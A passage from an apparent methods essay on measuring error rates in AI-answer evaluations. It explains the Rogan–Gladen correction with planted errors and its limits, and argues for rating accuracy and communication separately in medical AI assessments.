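Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect test. Recent papers, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), apply it to AI systems that grade other AI systems, and the same arithmetic works for human raters.

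In an invented example, an expert panel rejects 120 of 1,000 AI answers, so it reports an error rate of 12%. The researchers have also mixed in 100 answers with planted errors, of which the panel accepts 60, and 100 verified answers, of which it accepts 95:

true error rate = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 20%

The answers would contain about 200 errors. The panel would have caught 80 of them, accepted the other 120 and wrongly rejected 40 correct answers.

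This estimate is rough. With only 100 planted errors, the panel's real false acceptance rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, which puts the true error rate between about 16% and 28%. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in H. If the panel accepts 92% of correct answers instead of 95%, the corrected figure falls to 12.5%, almost the same as the rate the panel reported.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes less stable when raters can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, because H − F is then close to zero. For the programmers who judged AI-written checks, H − F was 0.229, and dividing by that number makes any sampling error in the share rejected more than four times as large. The formula also has nothing to scale up when a grader reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges, concludes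 that a reported rate of zero gives no information about the true rate without independent human checks.

The most important assumption is that raters miss planted errors as often as natural ones. Suppose the panel in the example misses 60% of planted errors but 80% of the AI's own, which fit more smoothly into the surrounding text. The true error rate would then be about 47%, so the corrected estimate of 20% would be far too low, even though it would look more scientific than the original 12%.

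*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to make a similar assumption when it used the formula to correct an AI model's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar. It estimated the model's error rates on a calibration set that had no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, and it calls applying those rates to such pairs "plausible but untested".

Researchers can make the assumption more believable by reusing real mistakes by AI systems. But somebody had to find those mistakes first, so a collection of them will contain too few of the kind that everyone misses. It would also help to match planted errors to natural ones by subject, seriousness and position in the answer, and to report results separately for each type of error.

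The method also takes expert time. In the example, the test answers add 20% to the panel's work, and somebody has to write and verify them. Raters who know about the planted errors may become stricter than usual, so researchers have to spread the test answers throughout the real task. They must also remove the test answers afterwards from any data used for training or advice. No published trial seems to have corrected an expert panel's ratings of AI answers in this way.

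### Separate scores for accuracy and communication

One objection to these procedures is that readers need good style. A frightened patient may not be able to follow a correct list of bare facts, and headings can help a busy nurse find the right dose. Raters who see an answer without its original structure can't give it credit for how usable that structure made it.

Scoring accuracy and communication separately partly answers the objection. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared AI systems with primary care physicians in simulated consultations. It used scoring criteria written for each scenario, with clinical reasoning and communication as two of the seven categories. Ten scenarios had two patient actors each, and the total scores ranked the AI systems and physicians in nearly the same order both times (0.915, where 1 is identical). Rankings from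 a general scale used for every scenario were less consistent.

Consistent rankings do not rule out a halo effect, since the same pleasant manner could raise every rater's score for reasoning. The trial of sentence ratings gives more reason to suspect one. Bologna and colleagues' physicians used separate scales for correctness, relevance and risks even when they judged whole answers, yet they rated the short human answers much lower for correctness as wholes than sentence by sentence. Unless omissions explain the difference, presentation affected the correctness scores despite the separate scales. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked mismatched answers down for unrelated faults.

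Having different people rate accuracy and clarity might work better than having the same people rate both on separate scales. Experts could check the accuracy of each answer in a version rewritten in a standard style that keeps every claim and hedge, while the intended readers rate the original for clarity and usefulness. The readers should not judge safety, because the patients who rated answers from a German website could not tell which ones physicians considered harmful. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against a single panel, and it would require recruiting two groups and preparing two versions of every answer.

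The two scores should also be published separately. If they were averaged, good presentation could offset wrong advice, even though wrong advice may do more harm when it is easy to follow.
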